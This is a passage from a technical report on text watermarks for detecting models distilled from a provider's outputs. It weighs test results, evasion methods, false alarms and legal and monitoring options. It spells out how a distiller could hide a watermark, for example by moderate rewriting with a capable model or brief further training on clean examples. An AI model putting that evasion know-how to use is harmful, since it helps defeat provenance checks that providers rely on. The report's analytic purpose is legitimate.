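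The students differed as well. In the 2024 study, the green list had a two-token window, the developer retrained all the weights, and 5 per cent of the data came to about 700,000 marked tokens. Chang and colleagues used a three-token window and trained only a limited set of added weights, and a 10 per cent share gave their students only 190 marked traces. These differences matter as much as the type of access, because the same black-box test succeeded in 2024 with a share of about 10 per cent but failed on all of Chang and colleagues' mixtures. They ran no open-weight test on those mixtures, so we don't know what share one would need.

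### Learning from several teachers

A developer may also distil several companies' models at once. Each company's mark then covers only part of the data, and the marks can interfere with each other. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from a teacher with a green list and 100,000 from a teacher with SynthID-Text, both with a one-token window. The p-value for the green list was 6 × 10⁻⁹, up from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ in a student of that teacher alone, and the p-value for SynthID-Text was 0.003, up from 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Detection weakened partly because each teacher's share of the data was halved. The test used only about 10,000 tokens, so a larger one would probably still find both marks.

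When two green lists had exactly opposite keys, the marks cancelled out and neither was detectable. Two companies would not choose opposite keys by accident, but random keys also disagree in many windows. Detection became steadily harder as the team added teachers with random keys and kept the total amount of data constant. The student's score on a chat benchmark stayed about the same.

### The teacher's temperature

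Many providers let customers choose the sampling temperature, and a lower temperature leaves fewer uncertain token choices for the watermark to influence. If one token has a probability of 80 per cent and the only alternative has 20 per cent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the more likely token's probability to 94 per cent.

Chang and colleagues generated training traces at three temperatures and trained up to 100 students on each set. The owner in this experiment didn't know the temperature, so WM-Basin used only reference texts generated at a temperature of 1. The table gives the results for a three-token window.

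| Detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 5 / 1 / 0.1% | WM-Basin | 2024 black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 100 / 99 / 88 | 23 / 9 / 1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 99 / 93 / 62 | 12 / 2 / 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 71 / 51 / 22 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

The team's conclusion that a low temperature is an easy way to evade the 2024 test but not WM-Basin holds for a one-token window, where WM-Basin still detected at least 99 per cent of students at every temperature and threshold. With a three-token window, a distiller who chose a temperature of 0.5 would escape the strictest test nearly four times out of five. An owner who guessed the temperature might recover some of the lost detections by generating new reference texts at that temperature.

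### How the developer trains the student

Many developers save memory by training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. For each large table of weights, the adapter has two thin tables whose product is added to the original. The rank, r, is the width of the thin tables. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, which has about 4.2 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 has about 66,000 trainable weights and one of rank 512 has about 2.1 million.

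With a three-token window and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, WM-Basin's detection rate rose from 16 per cent at rank 16 to 100 per cent at rank 512. The number of passes through the data mattered less, and the detection rate was 78 per cent after a single pass. Chang and colleagues' main experiments used rank 512 and three passes, so their high detection rates depend partly on settings that favour detection. Ranks as low as 16 are common in practice, and a developer who chose one to save memory could escape detection by accident.

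The open-weight test shows the same pattern but with a larger margin for detection. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, even a student trained with an adapter gave very strong evidence. With full training, the p-value was 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³³ after three.

Xu and colleagues trained students in five ways, including full retraining and adapters on top of compressed models. In a black-box test on text the students hadn't seen, the ordinary green list gave average p-values between about 0.18 and 0.76, so it wasn't detectable in any of the five cases. The mark the team designed with a stand-in student remained stronger than the green list in all of them.

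### Compression

A developer may compress a model before deploying it to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Chang and colleagues applied six such operations to the same 100 students, with these results for a three-token window.

| | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | WM-Basin's detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 1 / 0.1% |
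|---|---|---|
| No compression | 70.7 | 95 / 80 |
| 8-bit weights | 70.0 | 99 / 85 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 77.3 | 94 / 77 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 57.6 | 82 / 49 |
| 4-bit weights, uneven steps (NF4) | 41.2 | 79 / 40 |
| 4-bit weights, even steps | 45.4 | 25 / 10 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 28.9 | 26 / 7 |

Mild compression left both the model and the mark intact, and the operations that hid the mark also ruined the student's ability to do mathematics. However, the best four-bit methods usually reduce accuracy far less than the two in this experiment. A developer who used one of those methods might keep a capable model, and these results don't show whether the mark would survive.

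Chang and colleagues explain the mark's survival by noting that compression moved the weights at least a thousand times further at right angles to the watermark direction than along it. This explains little, because the model has about three billion weights, and a random shift in that many dimensions has only about 0.002 per cent of its length along any given direction.

### Reinforcement learning and further training

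Distillation is rarely the last stage of training. Chang and colleagues trained some of their students further on data without the watermark. They trained 100 students on more worked examples, either code and science problems or mathematics problems in eight languages. They also trained groups of 10 to 20 students with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier. The table again gives results for a three-token window.

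| Detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 5 / 1 / 0.1% | WM-Basin | 2024 black-box test | Open-weight test | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 code and science traces | 6 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 3 / 1 | 98 / 95 / 73 | +2.4 |
| 1,206 multilingual mathematics traces | 21 / 4 / 0 | 15 / 5 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 97 | +6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 100 / 93 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | +0.5 |
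| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100 / 100 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 100 / 100 / 50 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | −0.3 |

The reinforcement learning runs were short. They moved the weights about a hundredth to a tenth as far as further training on worked examples did, and they hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. Leading developers run reinforcement learning for much longer, so the claim that WM-Basin survives it needs a larger test.

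Further training on worked examples in code and science cut the share of students that WM-Basin detected from at least 95 per cent to 1 per cent. The false positive rate was also 1 per cent, so the test did no better than chance. The open-weight test still detected 95 per cent of the same students. A competitor could therefore use fewer than 2,000 clean examples to hide the mark from every black-box test and slightly improve its model, but the mark would still be detectable if the weights were published.

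However, the open-weight test used the students' own training traces. On other text, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points, so the contrast depends on knowing the training texts as well as having the weights.

An owner who doesn't know the training texts may still be able to detect the mark after the student is trained again. Sander and colleagues took a student with 10 per cent marked training data and trained it further on conversations written by people. The open-weight p-value on new text from the teacher rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The team describes this as halving the significance, but the p-value became ten million times larger. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ is still strong evidence. The two-token window and the full retraining may explain why more of this mark survived.

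Further training on clean examples probably undid some of what Chang and colleagues' students had learned from the key, as ordinary text did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Chang and colleagues argue that further training leaves the watermark component of the weights in place, because at most 5.3 per cent of the change in the weights was along the watermark direction. But that share is thousands of times larger than chance would produce, and the movement was towards an unmarked model.

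*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning removed its marks, though this sometimes made the model worse. In one case, the perplexity of the model's text rose from 18.8 to 28.0. The paper argues that developers who rely on a language model for training data usually do so because they lack real data, so they may have little clean text for further fine-tuning. However, Chang and colleagues' student models needed very little clean text to lose their marks.

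### Countermeasures against the watermark

A developer who suspects a watermark can try to remove it, and Pan and colleagues tested three ways of doing so. The simplest was to rewrite the teacher's answers with an ordinary paraphrasing model before training the student on them. The second, targeted rewriting, also steered the wording away from tokens that the watermark seemed to favour. The third corrected the student's word choices as it generated text, without changing the training data. Targeted rewriting and correction both rely on an estimate of which tokens the key favours, and that estimate could also help someone forge a mark.

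The teacher was GLM-4-9b-chat, and the students, Llama-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, were each trained on 200,000 of its answers. The team used a strong green list (δ = 3) and a strengthened version of SynthID-Text, then counted the tokens the watermark favours in the students' text. The results are reported as median p-values.

| | No countermeasure | Ordinary rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Correction while writing |
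|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, green list, 1-token window, 30,000 tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Llama-7B, green list, 2-token window, 1 million tokens | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Llama-7B, SynthID-Text, 1-token window, 30,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SynthID-Text, 2-token window, 1 million tokens | 2 × 10⁻³² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary rewriting left a detectable trace of the green list with a one-token window, the mark the student had learned most firmly. Targeted rewriting removed the mark in every setting. The team says correction also removed it in every setting, but some of the p-values kept falling with more text. With Llama-7B and the one-token green list, the p-value was 0.10 on 10,000 tokens and 0.012 on 30,000. If that trend continued, the p-value would reach one in 100,000 at about 110,000 tokens, and black-box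 tests often use a million tokens. An unmarked student's p-value also fell, from 0.48 to 0.36, so a slight bias in the test may account for part of the trend.

Some of the SynthID-Text results have the opposite problem: the test is biased against detection. With no window or a two-token window, unmarked students scored about 0.99, when a fair test would give about 0.5, so the test could easily miss a faint mark.

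The methods differed greatly in how much they harmed the student's performance. The next table gives each method's range of scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions graded out of 10, across the two watermarks and three window settings.

| | Llama-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 2.64 | 2.78 |
| After distillation, no countermeasure | 3.86–4.24 | 2.88–3.21 |
| Ordinary rewriting | 2.90–3.40 | 1.28–1.87 |
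| Targeted rewriting | 2.01–3.04 | 1.16–1.31 |
| Correction while writing | 3.67–4.16 | 2.83–3.20 |

Both kinds of rewriting left the smaller student worse than it had been before distillation. Correction barely reduced quality and added about 7 milliseconds per token. Pan and colleagues suggest why a student can lose the watermark but keep the knowledge. They compared a student's predictions after many passages that ended in the same word. The effect of what it had learned about the subject varied with the whole passage, but the watermark's effect was nearly the same every time.

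Correction changes what the service returns but leaves the student's weights as they were. If a competitor publishes the weights, the owner can examine the model without the correction, so the open-weight test should work as before. The team didn't try this, and its black-box tests could not show this weakness.

The study covers one teacher and two small students, and its tests predate WM-Basin. It also provides little evidence on long windows, because with a three-token window the team found no mark in an untreated student and so had nothing to remove. WM-Basin can often detect such a mark, but Chang and colleagues tested it only against rewriting, not correction.

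### Rewriting with a more capable model

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the drawbacks of rewriting outweigh its benefits, but an appendix by Chang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They had a Qwen model rewrite the teacher's reasoning at three strengths, kept the final answers, and discarded any traces that failed their usual quality checks. They then trained 20 students at each strength. For a three-token window, they report results of the open-weight test on both the teacher's original traces and the rewritten traces that the students had seen.

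| Detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 5 / 1 / 0.1% | No rewriting | Mild | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM-Basin | 100 / 100 / 85 | 90 / 70 / 25 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 2024 black-box test | 35 / 10 / 0 | 10 / 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Open-weight test, original traces | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 95 | 55 / 25 / 15 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Open-weight test, rewritten traces | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 95 / 80 | 55 / 25 / 10 |

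Moderate rewriting of the traces defeated both black-box tests, and students trained on the rewritten traces solved more than 77 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for those trained on the originals. This undermines the team's claim that a distiller can avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy.

The rewriting model probably explains the difference from Pan and colleagues' result. They used Dipper, a model built only to paraphrase, while a Qwen model can follow a mathematical argument and may tidy it up. The tasks also differed, since general chat answers have no final result that a distiller could check to filter out bad rewrites.

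A shorter window helped against mild rewriting but not against stronger rewriting. With a one-token window, WM-Basin detected every student after mild rewriting, even at the strictest threshold. After moderate rewriting, it detected a third of them at a false positive rate of 5 per cent and none at 1 per cent.

Chang and colleagues conclude that moderate rewriting leaves the watermark in the student's weights and only hides it from tests that use the traces the owner can obtain. The high detection rates on rewritten traces support this, since some marked phrases evidently survived the rewriting and the students learned them. But an owner would need the competitor's training files to test with the rewritten traces. With only the original traces, the owner would miss three in four of these students at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

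### Marks designed to survive rewriting

Several teams have since looked for marks that don't depend on exact word sequences. The statement that Ma and colleagues planted survived an automatic paraphraser. They also tried a form of distillation designed to scrub token-level watermarks, and report that it lowers the student's accuracy because it in effect replaces the teacher's traces with weaker text from a student. A capable rewriting model would be a harder test than the paraphraser, since it might leave out a statement irrelevant to the problem.

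Yang and colleagues propose follow-up questions and other habits as a defence against paraphrasing, but in their robustness test they paraphrased the users' questions, not the teacher's answers. The teacher kept about 66 per cent of the behaviour under that test, and the students kept 21 to 112 per cent as much as the teacher, depending on the model family. The test doesn't address the attack that motivated the work, because a distiller who rewrites the answers could remove a habit directly.

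*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) instead builds the mark into the model's weights. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and is meant for an owner whose model has been stolen outright. The reported detection rate was 79 to 81 per cent after distillation into an ordinary model and 60 to 65 per cent after 1,000 steps of further training of the stolen model. These figures suggest that such a mark can survive some changes that hide a token-level watermark, but they may not apply to a customer who has only bought answers and doesn't have the weights.

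### The factors side by side

Unless the table gives a p-value, the figures are detection rates at a 1 per cent false positive rate with a three-token window. The black-box figures from Chang and colleagues are for WM-Basin.

| Factor | Black-box tests | Open-weight test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small marked share of the training data | No better than chance at 10% or less, above 90% from a 75% share | p below 10⁻⁵ at a 5% share, with a different watermark and training method | Chang and colleagues; Sander and colleagues |
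| Two teachers with different watermarks | p rises from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green list and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text | Not tested | Pan and colleagues |
| Teacher's temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | Falls from 99% to 51% | Not tested | Chang and colleagues |
| Small adapter | 16% at rank 16, 100% at rank 512 | p rises from 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹ when an adapter replaces full training | Chang and colleagues; Sander and colleagues |
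| Mild compression | Almost no change | Not tested | Chang and colleagues |
| Short reinforcement learning | 93–100% | 100% on known training traces | Chang and colleagues |
| Further training on clean examples | 1–4% | 95–100% on known training traces; in another experiment, p rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ on new text | Chang and colleagues; Sander and colleagues |
| Moderate rewriting by a capable model | 0% | 25% on the original traces, 95% on the rewritten ones | Chang and colleagues |
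| Targeted rewriting | No mark found, but the student loses much of its quality | Not tested | Pan and colleagues |
| Correction while writing | Faint trace or none, at almost no cost in quality | Not tested, but the weights don't change | Pan and colleagues |

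## Deciding what a positive or negative test proves

A low p-value is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the suspect's word choices are unrelated to the key, but it doesn't show how the connection arose. A competitor may have collected millions of answers through false accounts, or may have trained in good faith on web pages that other people wrote using the teacher model.

### What a random key can establish

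Someone who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on their text has to show how the model would have behaved without it, but they can't retrain a commercial model to find out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that comparing the published text with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve this. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter.

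A random code hidden in the text avoids the problem if it doesn't influence anything else people publish. The owner can rank it against codes that were never used, much as WM-Basin ranks the real key against decoys. Zhang and colleagues treat a watermark key as a code of this kind. But people quote and republish watermarked answers because they are useful, and the copies carry the mark. A developer's model can pick up the mark by training on those copies, even if the developer never used the teacher.

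When millions of customers receive watermarked text, a suspect model's text can come to depend on the watermark's key without distillation. Chang and colleagues write that "the dependence can only arise through the distillation path", but this was true in their experiments, where marked text reached the students only through training sets that the team had prepared.

A positive result also does not show who collected the text, whether they knew its source, how much of it the developer used or how much it helped. The p-value is a poor guide to how much was used, because it depends on the number of tokens tested. If chance gives 50 per cent favoured tokens and the suspect model produces 50.5 per cent, the p-value is 0.16 with 10,000 tokens and below 10⁻²³ with a million. An owner should therefore report the size of the excess over chance as well as the p-value.

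A clear watermark in a student model does not mean the student benefited much from the teacher's outputs. The Gemma students in Chang and colleagues' experiment picked up the watermark but learned little mathematics.

### How an innocent model can pick up the mark

Many developers train on public collections of model outputs. Hugging Face's OpenR1-Math, for example, contains solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1. If a customer published a similar collection from a watermarked model, any model trained on it could test positive. A model could also test positive if its developer paid contractors for human-written examples and some of the contractors secretly used a watermarked chatbot.

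Ordinary web pages are another source of watermarked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up, translates or formats. Anthropic explains that proofreading leaves only a few corrections for the watermark to act on, whereas Claude chooses every word of a translation. A company that has Claude translate its website into ten languages therefore publishes ten watermarked versions of a text that people wrote.

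A developer's model can also inherit the watermark from a student of the teacher, without being trained on the teacher's own text. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark for image generators that passes to a model trained on marked images. It reports that when the second model had the same design as the original, the detector recognised 99.7 per cent of the second model's images at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Anyone who trained a third model on those images would be using marked material.

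In text, the mark weakens along such a chain if each developer mixes in other data. In the earlier example, a student that took a tenth of its training text from the teacher continued "a wide" with "range" about 54 per cent of the time instead of 50. If another developer takes a tenth of its text from that student, the new model will choose "range" about 50.4 per cent of the time. A developer who trained only on the student's text could produce a model marked as strongly as the student.

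Developers already build on each other's models, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 predates Claude's watermark, but a later model trained on watermarked Claude text could pass the watermark on to another company's model, even if that company had never used Claude.

Outsiders may be able to imitate a watermark, which is called forgery or spoofing, so marked text may not have come from the teacher model. *DHMark* (2026) warns that a positive result no longer proves where text came from if a public detection method also lets people construct marked text.

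### Why compulsory marking makes innocent exposure more common

Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark the text they generate for ordinary customers as well as anything a distiller collects. Ordinary customers, unlike distillers, often publish what they receive. The amount of marked text on the web will therefore grow, and so will the number of models trained on some of it by developers who never distilled the provider's model.

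The statistical tests can't distinguish exposure to watermarked web text from a distillation campaign if both involve the same key. WM-Basin's decoy keys don't help, because nobody has published text marked with them. The real key would rank above the decoys for a model that learned its preferences from the web, just as it does for a distilled model. Public models released before the watermark was deployed can't control for web exposure either, because their training data didn't contain it.

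Experiments so far only hint at how strong a stray mark could be. WM-Basin did no better than chance when a tenth or less of a small training set was marked, so occasional marked web pages probably wouldn't trigger it. An open-weight test can find much fainter traces. A model trained on trillions of tokens also gets enough examples of common windows to learn even a slight preference accurately. An owner who uses the more sensitive test may therefore be more likely to accuse a developer who only collected web pages.

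### Telling stray exposure from a campaign

The strength of the signal, the subject matter in which it appears and the provider's account records can help to distinguish between the possible sources. The table shows the pattern to expect from each.

| Source of the mark | Where the suspect should show it | Other models that should show it | What account records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Weakly, in ordinary prose on many subjects | Most models trained on recent web pages | Nothing unusual |
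| A public dataset | Mainly in the dataset's subject, perhaps strongly | Other models trained on the dataset | Possibly the account that produced the dataset |
| A student of the teacher | In the subjects copied from the student | The student, usually more strongly | Requests linked to the student's developer |
| A direct campaign | In the subjects that the accounts asked about | None, unless someone shared the text | Many requests on those subjects before the suspect's release |

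The owner can check for web exposure most directly by testing recent models from developers it has no reason to suspect. If these models show a similar excess of favoured tokens, the web is the likely source. The owner can also run the ordinary text detector over public datasets to find which ones contain watermarked text.

Chang and colleagues point out that a positive WM-Basin result identifies a subject in which the suspect's text carries the mark. Suppose the suspicious accounts asked for competition mathematics, and the mark appears in the suspect's answers on that subject but not in its press releases or translations. Ordinary web pages are then an unlikely source of the mark, although a public mathematics dataset could produce the same pattern.

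If the suspect model's weights are available, the owner can use account records for a more specific test. This compares the watermark signal on answers that the recorded accounts received with the signal on new marked answers of the same kind that nobody has received. A much stronger signal on the recorded answers would suggest that the model's developer trained on those texts. It wouldn't show who collected them, because the account holder may have sold or published them. A weak signal doesn't rule out distillation, since rewriting the answers or training the model further can hide even a large campaign.

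Xu and colleagues suggest marking only suspicious traffic, which would leave most of the text that ends up on web pages unmarked. A provider that has to mark everything could instead use a separate key for suspicious accounts. If a suspect model's output showed that key's watermark, it would be much harder to explain by training on ordinary web pages. But marked text would then reveal something about who obtained it, as it would with a separate key for each customer. Xu and colleagues did not test separate keys.

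### False alarms among 200 models

Suppose that an owner tests 200 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the owner runs 200 tests and reports only the one positive result, a result that was likely to occur by chance will look like a one-in-a-hundred event.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 1 per cent across 200 models, the owner would flag only p-values of 0.00005 or less. WM-Basin can't produce a p-value that low with its usual 1,000 keys. It would need 20,000, which would take about 9,000 hours on one graphics processor.

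Every extra subject, sampling temperature or key adds to the number of tests. An owner who checks 200 models against 1,000 customer keys runs 200,000 tests. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys a detector tries.

The 87 per cent figure assumes that the tests are independent, but tests that share a key are not. At a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent, testing 200 models that were not distilled from the owner's model should produce about ten false alarms, but with the worst key in Chang and colleagues' check it would produce about fifty. An owner with such a key could mistake these false alarms for evidence of copying across the industry.

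### What one result does to a suspicion

What a single test proves depends on how likely distillation was beforehand. Suppose the owner's other evidence puts the probability at 10 per cent. The owner then runs a test with a detection rate of 45 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, WM-Basin's overall figures with a three-token window. Among 10,000 such suspects, the expected results are as follows.

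| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's text | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Not trained on it | 9 | 8,991 | 9,000 |

Of the 459 positives, 450 are correct, so a positive result raises the probability from 10 to about 98 per cent. Of the 9,541 negatives, 550 are wrong, so a negative result lowers it only to about 6 per cent.

The 98 per cent depends heavily on the initial probability that the suspect had distilled the teacher. If the owner had picked the suspect with little reason and that probability was 1 per cent, a positive would raise it to about 82 per cent. The 98 per cent also allows for chance matches but not for innocent exposure, which can cause far more false positives when chance matches are this rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of the developers who never distilled the teacher have models that picked up enough of the mark from public sources to test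 positive. That adds 180 false positives to the original nine, and the probability that a positive suspect had distilled the teacher falls from 98 to about 70 per cent.

A negative is more informative when the test is more sensitive. With a one-token window, WM-Basin detected 79 per cent of students at the same false positive rate, and a negative would lower the suspicion from 10 to about 2 per cent. But these detection rates come from favourable conditions. If the student has had further training on clean examples, or the questions are on the wrong subject, the test may do no better than chance, and a negative would then leave the suspicion at 10 per cent.

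### Committing to the key in advance

An outsider, such as a judge, also has to consider whether the owner is honest. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) hid 64-bit codes in spiking neural networks, which pass signals as pulses. None of 30,000 random keys matched any of their 20 marked models. But someone who inspects a model first can choose a key that matches it, even if nobody marked the model with that key.

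Riaño and colleagues address this with a timestamped commitment. Before release, the owner hashes the key and the details of the model and registers the hash with an outside timestamp service. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but the owner can't later find a different key that produces it. In a dispute, the owner shows the key to an examiner, who recomputes the hash. For a text watermark, the owner would also have to show that the deployed teacher used the key, for example with dated answers that carry the mark.

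Committing to evidence in advance doesn't stop an owner from choosing it dishonestly. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested six methods of proving that someone had stolen an image classifier. Their dishonest accuser committed in advance to images altered so that many classifiers mislabel them in the same way. At the threshold the team considered most sensible, this produced false claims against independently trained models under all six methods. The falsely claimed models included the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

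With a text watermark, a dishonest owner could draw many keys and commit to the one that innocent models happen to follow most closely. The owner could also mislead a judge by committing to 1,000 keys and later revealing whichever one matched. At a threshold of 0.001 for each key, an innocent model would match at least one with a probability of about 63 per cent if the results were independent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge either generate the secret material or test it on independently trained models. A neutral party could draw the watermark key and test it on models released before the key was first used, which can't have learned it.

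### Keeping the key secret

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) warns that an owner who publishes the key to prove a claim may spoil the watermark, since others could use the key to imitate or remove it. The owner could instead show the key to an examiner in confidence, or switch to a new key before disclosing the old one. But text marked with the old key would stay in circulation, and the disclosure would make it much weaker evidence in later cases.

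A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *PVMark* (2025) describes working versions for several text watermarks, including the green list and SynthID-Text, in which the owner proves that the detector ran with the key they committed to earlier. *VOW* (2026) ties each detection to a key and a detector description that the owner committed to beforehand, and also hides the text from the detection service.

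Both systems test whether a text carries a watermark, not whether a model learned from watermarked text. The 2024 black-box test mostly adds up the same kind of token scores, so their approach could plausibly extend to it. Extending it to WM-Basin would be harder, because a proof would have to cover gradients from a three-billion-parameter model.

### A neutral examiner and a registered test

Neutral examination of a watermarking service is still only a proposal. Chang and colleagues allow for an authorised third party to run WM-Basin in place of the owner, but they ran every experiment on models they hosted themselves. Nemecek and colleagues report that outside auditors have no access to providers' keys or detector calibration, and that no body accredits such audits.

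Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement agencies and independent researchers, among others, so some outsiders can check individual texts. But according to Nemecek and colleagues, public interfaces to existing detectors return a verdict instead of the score. A distillation test adds up faint evidence over thousands of answers, and an examiner who received only verdicts would lose much of that evidence.

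Registration would limit the owner's freedom to keep trying until something matched. Before querying the suspect, the owner would register all the models to be tested, the subjects and questions, the amount of text, the threshold and the correction for multiple tests. With WM-Basin, the owner would also have to register the probe and the decoys. The owner would then publish every result, including the negatives.

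Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler form of this practice when they studied SynthID-Text's effect on quality. Before generating any text, they decided to count a change of up to five percentage points in the share of correct programs as equivalent. One model's loss was within this limit, but its margin of error extended just past it, so they reported a small loss instead of equivalence. Their study compared quality, and a registered test of a suspected distiller is still only a proposal.

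## Acting on a finding, and the alternatives to watermarking

An owner who gets a positive test result can close accounts, rely on its contract, bring another legal claim, inform a government or publish the result. Each option requires facts that the test doesn't provide.

### What else the owner has to show

To close accounts, the provider has to know which ones collected the text. A watermark with one shared key can't identify them, because every customer's answers carry the same mark. The provider needs its own records of who asked what, and these are often reason enough to close an account without a watermark test. Testing a released model also comes too late to stop the collection of its training text. Closing accounts has a limited effect, since Anthropic found that resellers replace each banned account with a new one.

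A contract claim requires an agreement between the two sides. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page for developers, states that its usage policy and terms of service prohibit illicit distillation. Anthropic would still have to show that the competitor, or someone acting for it, had accepted those terms. Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis from an investment firm, points out that the law treats how a distiller got the answers separately from how it trained on them. A watermark is evidence only about the training. One of Variant's examples is a router, a service that passes its customers' requests to Anthropic's paid interface and collects the traces. A competitor that bought those traces might never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, even if its model clearly carried the watermark.

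Copyright is an uncertain alternative. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can hold copyright in an AI system's outputs. American copyright law requires a human author, so a positive watermark test could help the defendant by confirming that a machine chose the words. To claim a trade secret, the model's owner would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the copied material secret, which is easier to argue for hidden reasoning than for answers sold to millions of customers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes that existing US laws offer some tools but probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked campaigns.

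A government can act on evidence that would not win a lawsuit, but it will want to know who ran the campaign and why the public should care. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Anthropic addressed both points in a letter to US senators in June. Anthropic attributed the fake accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, and argued that distillation was helping China to catch up with Claude Mythos Preview. A watermark could also have shown that a Qwen model had learned from Claude's text, but not who was behind the accounts.

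A company can publish an accusation without meeting any formal standard of proof, but the accused company and its supporters will reply. In Chen and Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng, former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. Better statistics would help against a flat denial, provided a neutral examiner could repeat the test, but they would not answer Tian's objection, which concerns Anthropic's motives and the legitimacy of distillation.

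### The evidence behind the accusations so far

As of early December 2026, no public accusation or lawsuit appears to have relied on a documented watermark test. Bessent's television remark in July comes closest, but he named neither a watermark nor a test.

Anthropic based its accusation in February on account metadata, infrastructure and prompts. Request metadata led the company to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A single request for data analysis with full reasoning looks harmless, but Anthropic describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Evidence of this kind can identify the people and companies responsible, which a watermark test can't do.

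### Why a watermark doesn't stop copying

A watermark that leaves a model's answers just as useful to customers also leaves them just as useful to distillers. In experiments by Sander and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, students trained on watermarked traces did about as well as those trained on unwatermarked ones.

A watermark can therefore prevent copying only by deterring it. Suppose that distillation saves a developer 50 million dollars, that a test would detect it 45 per cent of the time, and that one detection in five leads to a penalty. The expected penalty is larger than the saving only if the penalty itself exceeds

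50 / (0.45 × 0.2) ≈ 556 million dollars.

These figures are invented, except for the detection rate, which is WM-Basin's with a three-token window at its strictest threshold. They show that weak enforcement undermines deterrence as much as a weak test does. Even if the test detected every student, the penalty would have to exceed 250 million dollars. A developer who expects a test can also lower the detection rate by rewriting the traces or training the student further.

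### Watching accounts

In the summary of their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions to American AI companies:

1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour;
2. subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them; and
3. share intelligence between model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access.

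Watermarking is not among the agencies' suggested actions. For the first action, they suggest looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and accounts with as much traffic as a large enterprise. The third action addresses the way distillers spread requests over several providers and routes, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Distillers' software also switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

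Monitoring can stop a campaign before the competitor has finished its model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that by October the company had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up false accounts. Monitoring also requires the provider to analyse what its customers ask, although it needs much of the same information to investigate other kinds of misuse.

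### Withholding the reasoning

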